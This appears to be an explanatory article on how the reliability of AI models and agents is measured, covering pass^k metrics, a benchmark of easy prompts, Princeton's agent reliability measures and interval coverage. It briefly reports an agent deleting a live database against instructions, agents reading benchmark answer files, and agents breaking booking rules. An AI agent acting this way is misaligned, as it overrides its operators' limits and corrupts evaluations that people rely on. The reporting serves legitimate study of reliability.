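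Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote programs, using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts works. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each. The higher figure is meaningful for code because automatic tests can pick out the version that works. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed, for customer service, where nobody filters the attempts. A simulated customer asks an AI agent to, for example, exchange a lamp or change a flight. GPT-4o, the best model at the time, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Newer models do much better on single attempts. *XYEval* (2026) reports a score of 89.5% for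 GPT-5.5 on the retail tasks of a successor test.

If GPT-4o had a 61% chance of solving every task, its pass^8 would have been 2%. The real figure was much higher because the model solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. Benchmark scores average over tasks, so they depend on how the failures are spread. A model that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth has a pass@4 and a pass^4 of 90%. A wide gap between the two measures therefore means that results vary from run to run.

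In practice, evaluators run each task n times and count the c successes. They then estimate

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k) and pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If a model gets five of six runs right, only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four runs are free of errors, so its pass^4 is 33%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, and estimates made that way are too high on average.

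### 544 easy prompts

On November 24, 2026, Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark of questions that most people can answer. It has 544 prompts, of which 316 include an image (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that need the same skill. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word, in order. The answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue. The other prompts in that family show different writing and ask about the second letters, the vowels or the second consonants.

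People working without tools got 90.8% of the original prompts right, typically within a minute or two. This figure is somewhat inflated because the team had already dropped every prompt that fewer than three of the same four people solved. Accuracy was 80.3% before those prompts were dropped.

The team tested 18 models, which answered each prompt six times without web search or other tools. The main measure, family pass^4, is the chance that a model gets sixteen answers right when it answers each of a family's four prompts four times. For a family in which the model got cⱼ of six answers right on prompt j,

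family pass^4 = ∏ⱼ C(cⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4).

One wrong answer among the 24 cuts a family's score to a third. Family pass@4, by contrast, is the chance that at least one of the 16 answers is right.

The table shows the top five models and two others. The last column is pass@1 raised to the sixteenth power, which is what family pass^4 would be if every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong.

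| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
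| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts and 100% on family pass@4, but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. With only 136 families, the pass^4 scores have margins of error of about 4 to 6 points, so the ranking of the top models is uncertain.

Plain accuracy (pass@1) ranks the 18 models almost the same way as family pass^4, apart from a few neighbouring pairs, so a buyer who only wants the best model could use pass@1. But the gaps between models can be very different on the two measures. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on pass@1 and by 29.4 on family pass^4. Pass@1 is still the better measure for someone who asks each question once, because family pass^4 counts fifteen right answers out of sixteen as a failure. Family pass^4 suits a company that automates many similar checks and cannot tolerate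 a mistake in any of them.

### Repeated mistakes

If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get four answers in a row right 88.5% of the time and sixteen in a row right 61% of the time. The top five models have an average accuracy of almost exactly 97%, but they got all sixteen right 85.8% of the time, which is close to the rate independent errors would give for four. Repeating a prompt therefore adds little risk, because a model that gets it right once will usually get it right again. Many errors also recur when the prompt is repeated.

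GPT-6.2 Astra is an extreme case, with about a dozen prompts it cannot do and almost no errors on the rest. Of its 3,264 answers, 73 were wrong, and its published scores fit only one pattern: eleven prompts wrong in all six runs, one wrong in five runs and two wrong once. With less reasoning before each answer, its pass@4 was the same, 97.9%, but its pass^4 fell to 90.7%. The extra reasoning apparently removed intermittent errors but not persistent ones.

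Weaker models vary more from run to run. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite has a gap of 31 points between pass@4 and pass^4, so it gets many prompts right only some of the time. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and the other half from prompts with mixed results.

Failures are concentrated on particular prompts, but those prompts are spread across families. If failures on the four prompts in a family were independent, Gemini 4 Carbon's pass^4 of 93.8% would give it a family pass^4 of 77.4%. The actual figure is 80.5%, and the difference was under eight points for each of the top twelve models. In most families where one of these models failed, it failed on only one of the four prompts. That prompt was the original about a quarter of the time, as expected by chance. An evaluator who tests only one version of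 each task will therefore miss many failures.

Kelly and colleagues conclude from the near-perfect family pass@4 scores that leading models rarely lack the underlying ability. But a pass requires only one right answer in sixteen, so a model can pass while failing the same prompt every time. The scattering across families is better evidence for their view. A model that reads the colors correctly on three signs can evidently read colors, even if something about the fourth sign causes it to fail.

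Persistent errors call for different precautions from intermittent ones. The check against hallucination described earlier, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree, can catch an intermittent error but will miss one that the model repeats word for word. A single test run is enough to find a persistent error, though it can easily miss an intermittent one.

Asking a second model may not help either, because models from different companies often fail on the same prompt. In one family of four prompts about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt. Together, the 18 models got 78 of 108 answers to that prompt wrong, but only 11 of 324 answers to the other three.

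Such agreement can also be a sign of a faulty answer key, since a wrong reference answer looks like a persistent error. The human volunteers solved only the original prompts, but the team's audit had already removed 115 of 251 families for faults such as ambiguous wording or wrong reference answers. Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed a sample of the remaining failures and judged only 3% of the wrong answers to be possibly right. This is reassuring for most of the models, but GPT-6.2 Astra had only about a dozen persistent failures, so even two or three bad reference answers would noticeably change its result.

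### Errors in reading images

About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image. That share is high partly because 58% of the prompts include an image. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models tested, classified the errors, but a second model classified a similar share as visual (72%).

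Extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. When Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high reasoning effort, its family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's visual score fell from 62.1% to 47.9%.

People showed the opposite pattern. Before the team removed the harder prompts, human accuracy was highest on visual questions (84%) and lowest on mathematical and rule-following ones (76%). A user who assumes that the same questions are easy for a model is therefore likely to trust it most on visual questions, where it is least accurate.

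Family pass^4 ignores severity. When a model failed a prompt, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element 40% of the time, and this counts the same as nonsense. Refusals count as failures too. Claude Opus 5.5 refused only 1.6% of the time, but this lowered its family pass^4 from 67.4% to 63.0%. Penalizing refusals is reasonable here because the prompts are harmless and the answers are in plain view.

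### Prompts that models had already failed

Humanity's First Exam includes an original prompt only if at least one of five older models failed it at least once in four runs, and it applies the same rule to variants with a panel of seven models. Its error rates therefore do not show how often models get easy questions wrong in general. If, hypothetically, one easy question in twenty passed this filter, and a model got 2.2% of those wrong and none of the others, its error rate on easy questions would be 0.11%. Nobody can calculate the actual rate this way without knowing what fraction of easy questions passes the filter.

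The filter is also biased toward persistent errors. A prompt that all five models always fail is certain to pass the filter. If each model fails a prompt 1% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in their twenty answers is 18%. The exam may therefore overstate the share of models' errors on easy questions that are repeated mistakes.

Sixteen of the 18 tested models came out after the team finished collecting prompts, so the team could not have chosen prompts because those models failed them. But the panel of seven models included three from Google, three from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. If new models share weaknesses with their predecessors, the exam contains more prompts that are hard for Google's and Anthropic's models, which may have contributed to OpenAI's lead. The effect is probably limited, because models from different companies often fail on the same prompt.

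Later versions of the exam may have a similar bias. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the company is offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still get wrong.

The exam is also weak evidence about long tasks, because each prompt needs only one reply. An agent working through many steps has more chances to go wrong, but it can also notice and correct mistakes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) had agents attempt 507 business tasks twenty times each. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once but only 18% every time. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts, with 58%, but second on pass^20, the share of tasks solved in all twenty attempts, with 47%. On these longer tasks, unlike on the exam's short prompts, accuracy was a poor guide to which model would succeed every time.

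## AI agents: twelve reliability measures beside the success rate

An AI agent takes actions as it works, such as cancelling a booking or deleting a file, so a failed task can leave damage behind. In 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company's live database despite instructions forbidding it. A success rate counts this as one failed task, the same as saving a file under the wrong name.

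Rabanser and colleagues, a team at Princeton University, cite the Replit case in their study of agent reliability, which they presented in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They add twelve measures to the success rate. The measures fall under four dimensions, which the team drew from safety practice in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and other industries:

- Consistency means behaving the same way under the same conditions. US aviation rules, for instance, require flight-critical software to be deterministic.
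- Robustness means coping with conditions that are not ideal, as when car makers test how a vehicle responds to a failed sensor.
- Predictability means failing in ways that people can foresee. Nuclear engineers model thousands of possible failures before a plant runs.
- Safety means that failures do limited harm. In aviation, the target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues do not estimate this probability, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure for an agent or which tasks and conditions it will face. Their scores run from 0 to 1, but an agent with a reliability of 0.87 does not necessarily work 87% of the time.

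| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| | Action types | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each action occurs |
| | Action order | 1 minus the average share of steps that must change to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of cost, time and so on, divided by the mean |
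| Robustness | Faults, environment, wording (three measures) | Success rate under the changed conditions divided by the normal rate, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the ECE |
| | Discrimination | AUROC |
| | Brier | 1 minus the Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of runs in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the runs that break a rule |

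### How the team tested the agents

The study tests 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, run code or read files. People typically answer over 90% of them correctly. The second consists of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, the customer service test described in the previous section. An agent solves one of these tasks only if the booking database ends up exactly as it should.

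Each agent attempted every task five times, and then again under three kinds of change. GPT-4o rewrote each instruction in five casual versions, with typos and abbreviations. The team also altered data formats, so that "14:00" became "2:00 PM", and made tool calls fail with a probability of 0.2, for example by timing out. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the record of each run for broken rules.

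### Which failures come back

The formula for outcome consistency starts from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is 50%. Dividing by this maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

1 − p(1 − p) / 0.25 = (2p − 1)².

Suppose agents X and Y both succeed 60% of the time. X always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and fails the other 40, so p is 1 or 0 for every task and X scores 1. Y has a 60% chance of solving each task and scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04.

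The operator of X can find the 40 failing tasks in testing and send them to staff, which isn't possible with Y. But if the operator doesn't do this, four in ten of X's customers will never get help, however often they ask, while a customer of Y who tries twice has an 84% chance of success. A consistent agent concentrates its failures on the same people, as system B did, and it gets the highest consistency score when all its failures fall on them.

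Few runs make an erratic agent look steadier than it is. With K runs per task, the expected score is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p) / K,

which gives Y 0.23 with five runs instead of 0.04. The first version of the paper had the opposite problem. An error in the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, so a task solved in four of five runs scored 0 instead of 0.36. Four readers reported the mistake, and the corrected scores are on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's live dashboard. Averaged over both benchmarks, they run from 0.55 to 0.87.

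GPT-5.2, a real agent, has almost the same success rate as X and Y. It solved 60.3% of the airline tasks, with an outcome consistency of 0.79. Both figures fit three runs of each task, although the paper describes five. With three runs, they imply that GPT-5.2 solved 12 or 13 of the 26 tasks every time, failed seven or eight every time, and had mixed results on six. Y would have had mixed results on about 19. GPT-5.2 is therefore much closer to X, and an operator could identify most of its failures by running the same tasks in advance.

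### How much reliability has improved

The next table gives results for the 26 airline tasks, with the models in order of release. The results come from Princeton University's pages on Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Google's models.

| Agent | Success rate | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Wording | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
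| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

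Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Averaged over both benchmarks, the success rate rose from 17% for the oldest model, Claude 3 Haiku, to 80% for the newest, Gemini 3.5 Flash, while overall reliability rose from 0.69 to 0.85. Whether the reliability gain is small depends on how it is measured, because the gap to a perfect reliability score roughly halved.

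However, about four-fifths of this gain came from predictability, which the overall score measures only by the Brier score, and that depends heavily on accuracy. If an agent claims 100% confidence on every task, its Brier and calibration measures both equal its success rate. Gemini 3.5 Flash came very close to this on the airline tasks, with a success rate of 80.8%, a calibration of 0.81 and a Brier measure of 0.82. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a success rate of 59.0% and scored 0.60 on both measures. Google's Flash models became better calibrated mainly because they were right more often, not because they expressed more doubt. GPT-5.5 had a success rate of 79.5% and a calibration of 0.89, higher than the 0.80 it would have scored by always claiming 100% confidence.

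When the team added the latest models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models), accuracy jumped again but reliability on τ-bench improved only slightly. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

### Consistency and rewording

Consistency improved least. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.60 for consistency of outcomes on GAIA, and its costs and running times varied from run to run by about half their average. Agents usually chose similar actions each time but in a different order. GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for action types and 0.53 for order, and this variation makes its work harder to audit even when the result is right.

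Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team suspects that larger models know more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more. An agent that keeps failing the same tasks also counts as consistent. Claude 3 Haiku solved 12.9% of the GAIA questions, the fewest of any agent, but tied for the highest outcome consistency (0.84) on Princeton University's GAIA leaderboard.

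The comparison between old and new models may not be quite fair. The team set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero wherever it could. Reasoning models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, do not offer this setting and ran with their defaults, so they may have varied more than older models for a reason unrelated to ability. The differences on the airline tasks are also small. If each task had three runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.86 against 0.79) is a difference of two tasks.

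Rewording instructions reduced agents' success more than technical faults did. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 31% of its successes when the questions were put in casual language, and Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 12%. With faults, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their successes. Rabanser and colleagues find this surprising, but the fault test was mild. According to the published pseudocode, the program that creates a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. If 20% of calls have a fault, only about 2% (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would end in an error that the agent has to handle.

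The rewording test may have been too harsh. GPT-4o had instructions to preserve every detail when rewording the tasks, but the only content filter the paper describes removed versions shorter than ten characters. GAIA accepts only an exact answer, so a rewrite that dropped a detail about the expected format would turn a right answer into a failure.

### Using an agent that knows its average

Discrimination improved on τ-bench, from 0.57 for GPT-5.2 to 0.72 for GPT-5.5, although the Gemini models stayed close to chance. On GAIA, it did not improve noticeably, and some of the newest models scored lower than older ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.77, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.57. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that agents find it easier to judge their work on τ-bench because the simulated customer reacts to it.

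Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refund requests, states 80% confidence on each and gets 800 right. Its operator can predict about 200 errors, set money aside for them and decide whether the agent is worth using. But the operator can't tell from the stated confidence which 200 requests the agent got wrong, so staff who check 200 at random will find about 40 of the errors.

If an agent's confidence doesn't separate right refunds from wrong ones, its operator has to check all 1,000 or none. When an error costs 10 and a check costs 1, each unchecked refund carries an expected loss of 2, so the operator should check them all, at a cost of 1,000. An agent with perfect discrimination would give the 200 wrong refunds the lowest confidence, and checking only those would cost 200. If a check costs 3, the first operator should check nothing and lose 2,000, while the second would spend 600 checking the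 200 doubtful refunds.

An agent whose confidence is consistently too high can be more useful than a calibrated one, as long as it is generally more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The operator can let it handle the half of the requests it is most confident about and pass the rest to staff. But its stated confidence levels are useless for setting a threshold. Rabanser and colleagues describe a hypothetical software team that blocks code changes whenever an agent reports a bug with more than 85% confidence, and later finds that predictions at 90% confidence are right only 55% of the time.

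### Safety and the overall score

Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. As mentioned earlier, it leaves out safety so that a good average can't hide rare catastrophes. Rabanser and colleagues want users to treat safety as a separate, hard requirement, but their safety score is an average too:

safety = 1 − P(rule broken) × average severity.

GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of its airline runs. The average severity of these violations was 0.6, so its safety score is 1 − 0.064 × 0.6 = 0.96. Low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so an average of 0.6 means at least one run was rated high. You can't tell this from the score, because an agent that committed only low-severity violations, in 15% of its runs, would also get 0.96.

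GPT-4o rated the severity of each violation from 0 to 10. Its instructions described scores of 6 to 8 as "high", with exposed personal data as an example, but the team counted these as medium. The finding that most violations were low to moderate in severity depends partly on this choice. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

The overall reliability score leaves out safety, so anyone who reads only that score can miss how often an agent breaks rules. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of its airline runs and had a safety score of 0.55, yet its overall reliability was 0.70, only slightly below Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.72.

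The three remaining dimensions can also offset one another. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both have an overall reliability of 0.81 on the airline tasks. GPT-5.2 is more consistent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solves more tasks and is better at distinguishing its successes from its failures. A company that must give every customer the same answer might prefer GPT-5.2, and one with staff to check doubtful cases might prefer Gemini 2.5 Pro.

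An agent can score well by doing nothing. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) cites a study in which do-nothing agents passed 38% of the airline booking tasks in a benchmark. This can happen when the test checks only the final database and the right response is to leave it unchanged. An agent that refused every request in the same words would have perfect consistency and robustness. If it stated 38% confidence each time, its Brier measure would be 0.76 and its overall reliability 0.92, higher than GPT-5.5's 0.89. Reliability therefore cannot replace accuracy, and Rabanser and colleagues want the two reported together.

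*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts many of the Princeton measures but rejects a composite score. It requires a minimum result for each measure, set before the tests begin, so an agent with excellent robustness could still fail on consistency. Somebody has to choose the minimums, but choosing them in advance at least prevents a company from fitting them to the agent it already wants to use.

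### Wrong answer keys

The original airline test had 50 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues kept 26 because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions.

Errors in a test's answer key make a well-calibrated agent look overconfident. Suppose an agent states 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time, but the key is wrong for 10 of 50 tasks. If the test marks all the agent's answers to those ten tasks as failures, its measured success rate is 0.8 × 95% = 76%, and it appears overconfident by 19 points.

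Princeton University's results for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting fit this pattern. The success rate was 51.6% on all 50 tasks and 67.7% on the 26 verified tasks. Calibration rose from 0.68 to 0.81, and discrimination from 0.62 to 0.75. The 24 rejected tasks may also be harder, which could explain some of the improvement.

Consistency did not reliably improve when the team removed the faulty tasks. This is because a wrong answer key can turn five successes into five failures, but the consistency score, (2p − 1)², is 1 in both cases. A faulty test can therefore still produce a high consistency score.

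GAIA had a different flaw, which could make agents look better than they were. Agents could read the answers in a file that came with the task, and many went to websites that host copies of the benchmark. File paths also contained the benchmark's name. The team closed these loopholes for the final version of the study.

### Does reliability follow from capability?

Rabanser and colleagues defend measuring reliability separately against the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. They accept that an agent that is always right is perfectly consistent and can truthfully claim certainty every time, but reply that current agents are far from that point and that researchers keep building harder benchmarks as models improve. Until agents reach that point, two with the same accuracy can differ as much as X and Y.

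The objection becomes stronger well before accuracy reaches 100%. If a is the average success rate, outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.04 at 60% accuracy, 0.36 at 80%, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. Similarly, an agent that always reports 100% confidence has an ECE of only 0.01 at 99% accuracy. Above about 95% accuracy, neither measure can add much information beyond the success rate.

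High accuracy does not limit the severity of an agent's failures or guarantee discrimination, meaning that the agent's confidence is lower on the tasks it fails. An agent with 99% accuracy that handles a million requests fails on 10,000 of them. The 99% figure doesn't show whether those failures are misspelled names or deleted databases, or whether the agent would warn anyone. In *New Paper*, a newsletter article about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put the threshold for unsupervised, high-stakes work at between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it.

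They also admit that reliability may be improving quickly, even if more slowly than accuracy. A straight line through their early results would reach perfect reliability in three years. They expect progress to level off, because going from 90% to 99% reliability should be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. The study does not test this assumption, and two years of data are not enough to settle it.

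Another objection is that consistency is not always desirable. People who use an agent for brainstorming want different ideas each time, and an agent that always takes the same steps may cope badly with an unexpected obstacle. Rabanser and colleagues answer that users can change the weights or drop a measure. That is reasonable for a company choosing an agent for its own use, but vendors could advertise with whichever weights rank their own products first.

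### How far the results carry over

Two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and results on one are a poor guide to the other. GPT-5.5 has a reliability of 0.89 on the airline tasks but 0.79 on GAIA. Caban also cites experiments by Seshadri and colleagues in which success rates on τ-bench's retail tasks differed by up to nine points depending on which language model played the customer. When real people played the customer, agents served speakers of African American Vernacular English less well than speakers of Standard American English, a difference that none of the twelve measures would reveal.

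The team also used only one scaffold per benchmark. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and feeds the results back to it. A different scaffold might retry failed steps or ask for confirmation before a purchase, so the scores measure the model and its scaffold together. The safety scores depend on the judgment of GPT-4o, which is older than most of the models it assessed, and the automated severity grades discussed earlier were often unreliable.

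*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adopts the four dimensions and adds others for agents that act on the outside world. One is recoverability, which includes how quickly an operator can detect and undo a failure. For the company that lost its database, a working backup would have mattered more than the agent's consistency score.

After the Replit case and similar incidents, Rabanser and colleagues argued that their measures could have given early warning of them. Their study does not test whether agents with higher scores cause fewer incidents in use, and it includes none of the leading models of December 2026. GPT-6 Astra repeated most of its successes on the business tasks in the previous section, which suggests that consistency on long tasks may have improved since the Princeton tests.

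## Language models' 95% and 99% intervals: how often they contain the truth

The Princeton study asked agents how sure they were of a finished task. For questions about quantities, an evaluator can instead ask a language model for ranges and measure coverage, the share of ranges that contain the true value.

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested models' intervals on FermiEval, a set of estimation questions from Science Olympiad contests. One question asks how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). The reference answers and the ends of the models' intervals were all whole powers of ten. The team used 500 questions to fit its corrections to the intervals and another 500 to test them. Small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI gave 99% intervals that contained the answer only 65% of the time on average, so they missed 35 times as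 often as the stated level implies.

Asking GPT-4o-mini for a higher confidence level hardly changed how often its intervals contained the truth. They did so for 63% of questions at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. With 500 questions, each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so these differences could easily be chance.

Some of the shortfall may come from the test itself. The reference answers are approximate, and a wrong one lowers coverage at every confidence level, which would also make coverage appear to vary less between levels. The prompt also limited replies to 256 tokens (word fragments), which left little room to work out an estimate.

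### A hypothesis about the missing tails

Epstein and colleagues suggest a reason for the flat coverage, which they call the perception tunnel. Suppose a model has a full probability distribution over the possible answers, but uses only a slice of it each time it replies. The slice holds a share β of the total probability, and its position varies at random from one reply to the next. For an interval at level 1 − α, the model cuts α/2 off each end of the slice as if the slice were the whole distribution. If the full distribution is accurate, then

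coverage = β × (1 − α).

With β = 0.65, this gives coverage of 58.5%, 61.8% and 64.4% at nominal levels of 90%, 95% and 99%, close to GPT-4o-mini's results. Coverage can never exceed β, whatever level the user requests.

This is still only a hypothesis, and other explanations fit the same three numbers. For example, a model may have learned from human writing how wide a range usually is, and may adjust that width little for the confidence level. Asking the same question many times would help to test the hypothesis. If it is right, the α/2 quantile of the lower ends and the 1 − α/2 quantile of the upper ends should together form a correct interval. Epstein and colleagues prove that this follows from their assumptions, but they report no experiment that tests it.

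They found that the probabilities GPT-4o-mini assigned reflected more uncertainty than the ranges it stated. When they built intervals from the probability it gave to each power of ten, instead of asking it for a range, coverage rose substantially, to 85%, 89% and 90% at the three levels. The 99% intervals still missed the true value 10% of the time, ten times as often as they should.

### Newer models

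GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger model, gave 95% intervals that contained the true effect only 46% of the time on the *CausalDS* benchmark (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026). In this benchmark, agents analyse synthetic datasets to estimate causal effects, such as how much irrigation adds to soil erosion. The researchers generated the data from known equations, so they know the true effects. The twelve models tested each attempted the tasks three times, and 39% of their 2,231 usable intervals contained the true effect.

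That is about 62 intervals per model in each run. With 62 tasks, a coverage of 46% has a margin of error of about 12 points, and repeating the same tasks adds less information than new tasks would. GPT-6 Astra's exact coverage is therefore uncertain, but it is clearly far below 95%.

In 72% of the misses, the estimate was within 25% of the true effect but the interval was too narrow. It typically would have had to be 2.7 times as wide to contain the true effect. The agents usually computed their intervals with standard statistical methods such as the bootstrap, which repeats an analysis on resampled data. This measures how much the result depends on chance in the sample, but not whether the analysis was the right one. In one task with a true effect of 0.42, Claude Opus 4.8 estimated 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 in its three runs. The estimate depended on how the agent corrected for a variable that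 it could observe mostly through noisy measurements. Across all tasks, the intervals contained the true effect 79% of the time with clean measurements and 29% of the time with the noisiest ones.

Leban and colleagues cite three earlier studies with similar findings: FermiEval, *OpenEstimate* and *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) found that the estimates of six leading models were about as informative as five random observations from the real data. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for 400 population statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did before answering.

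Here the estimates themselves were often far off. Claude Haiku 4.5's typical error was about 90% of the true value. On a US health survey, the models' median estimate was 18%, while the true median was 40%. The intervals from Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, contained the true value 43% of the time, compared with 10% for Haiku. More reasoning widened the intervals but did not significantly increase how often they contained the true value.

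Forecasts gave better results. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) had eleven models predict 1,000 figures that later appeared in the news, such as the 2025 shortfall in the world's silver supply. The models could search an archive of older articles. No model's 90% intervals contained the true figure at least 90% of the time. Coverage was above 80% for most models on numbers between 1 and 10, but below 65% for most on numbers over 100,000.

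| Study | What the models estimated | Questions | Nominal level | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | Orders of magnitude | 500 | 99% | 65% on average |
| Hobor and colleagues | Population statistics | 400 | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Future figures in the news | 1,000 | 90% | 61.5% (DeepSeek V3.2) to 79.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Leban and colleagues | Causal effects | About 62 per model and run | 95% | 39% on average, 46% for GPT-6 Astra |

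The tasks differ too much for these figures to show that intervals have become worse since 2025. Leban and colleagues deliberately filled one of their two exams with noisy data. When Qin and Andriushchenko gave the same questions to successive models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the newer models' intervals generally contained the truth more often.

The interval score takes in both coverage and width:

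score = (U − L) + (2/α) × (distance from the true value to the interval).

L and U are the ends of the interval, the distance is zero if the true value lies between them, and lower scores are better. At a nominal level of 90%, each unit by which an interval misses adds as much to the score as 20 units of extra width. Like the Brier score, this score rewards forecasters for reporting what they actually believe. Qin and Andriushchenko applied it to the logarithms of the figures so that questions with answers in the billions would not dominate the results. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same coverage (about 75%), but GPT-5.1 scored clearly better because its intervals were narrower.

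### Single stated probabilities

Models also adjust too little for difficulty when they state a single probability, as they did in the life-table task in the first section. Michael and colleagues measure this with a slope, which is how much overconfidence rises as the best achievable chance of success falls. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as much as that chance does, and a slope of 1 means that confidence doesn't change with difficulty.

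The slope averaged 0.17 for five reasoning models and 0.73 for six ordinary chat models. Claude Haiku 3, with a slope of 0.996, was about as confident on a nearly impossible question as on an easy one. The reasoning models' average stated confidence (53.5%) was also very close to their average chance of being right (54.2%), while the chat models were overconfident by 14 percentage points. People's confidence also changes too little with the difficulty of the question.

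Some models state slightly less confidence than their accuracy warrants. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-5, the only one of the five that was reasonably well calibrated, answered 82% to 84% correctly and stated a confidence slightly below that.

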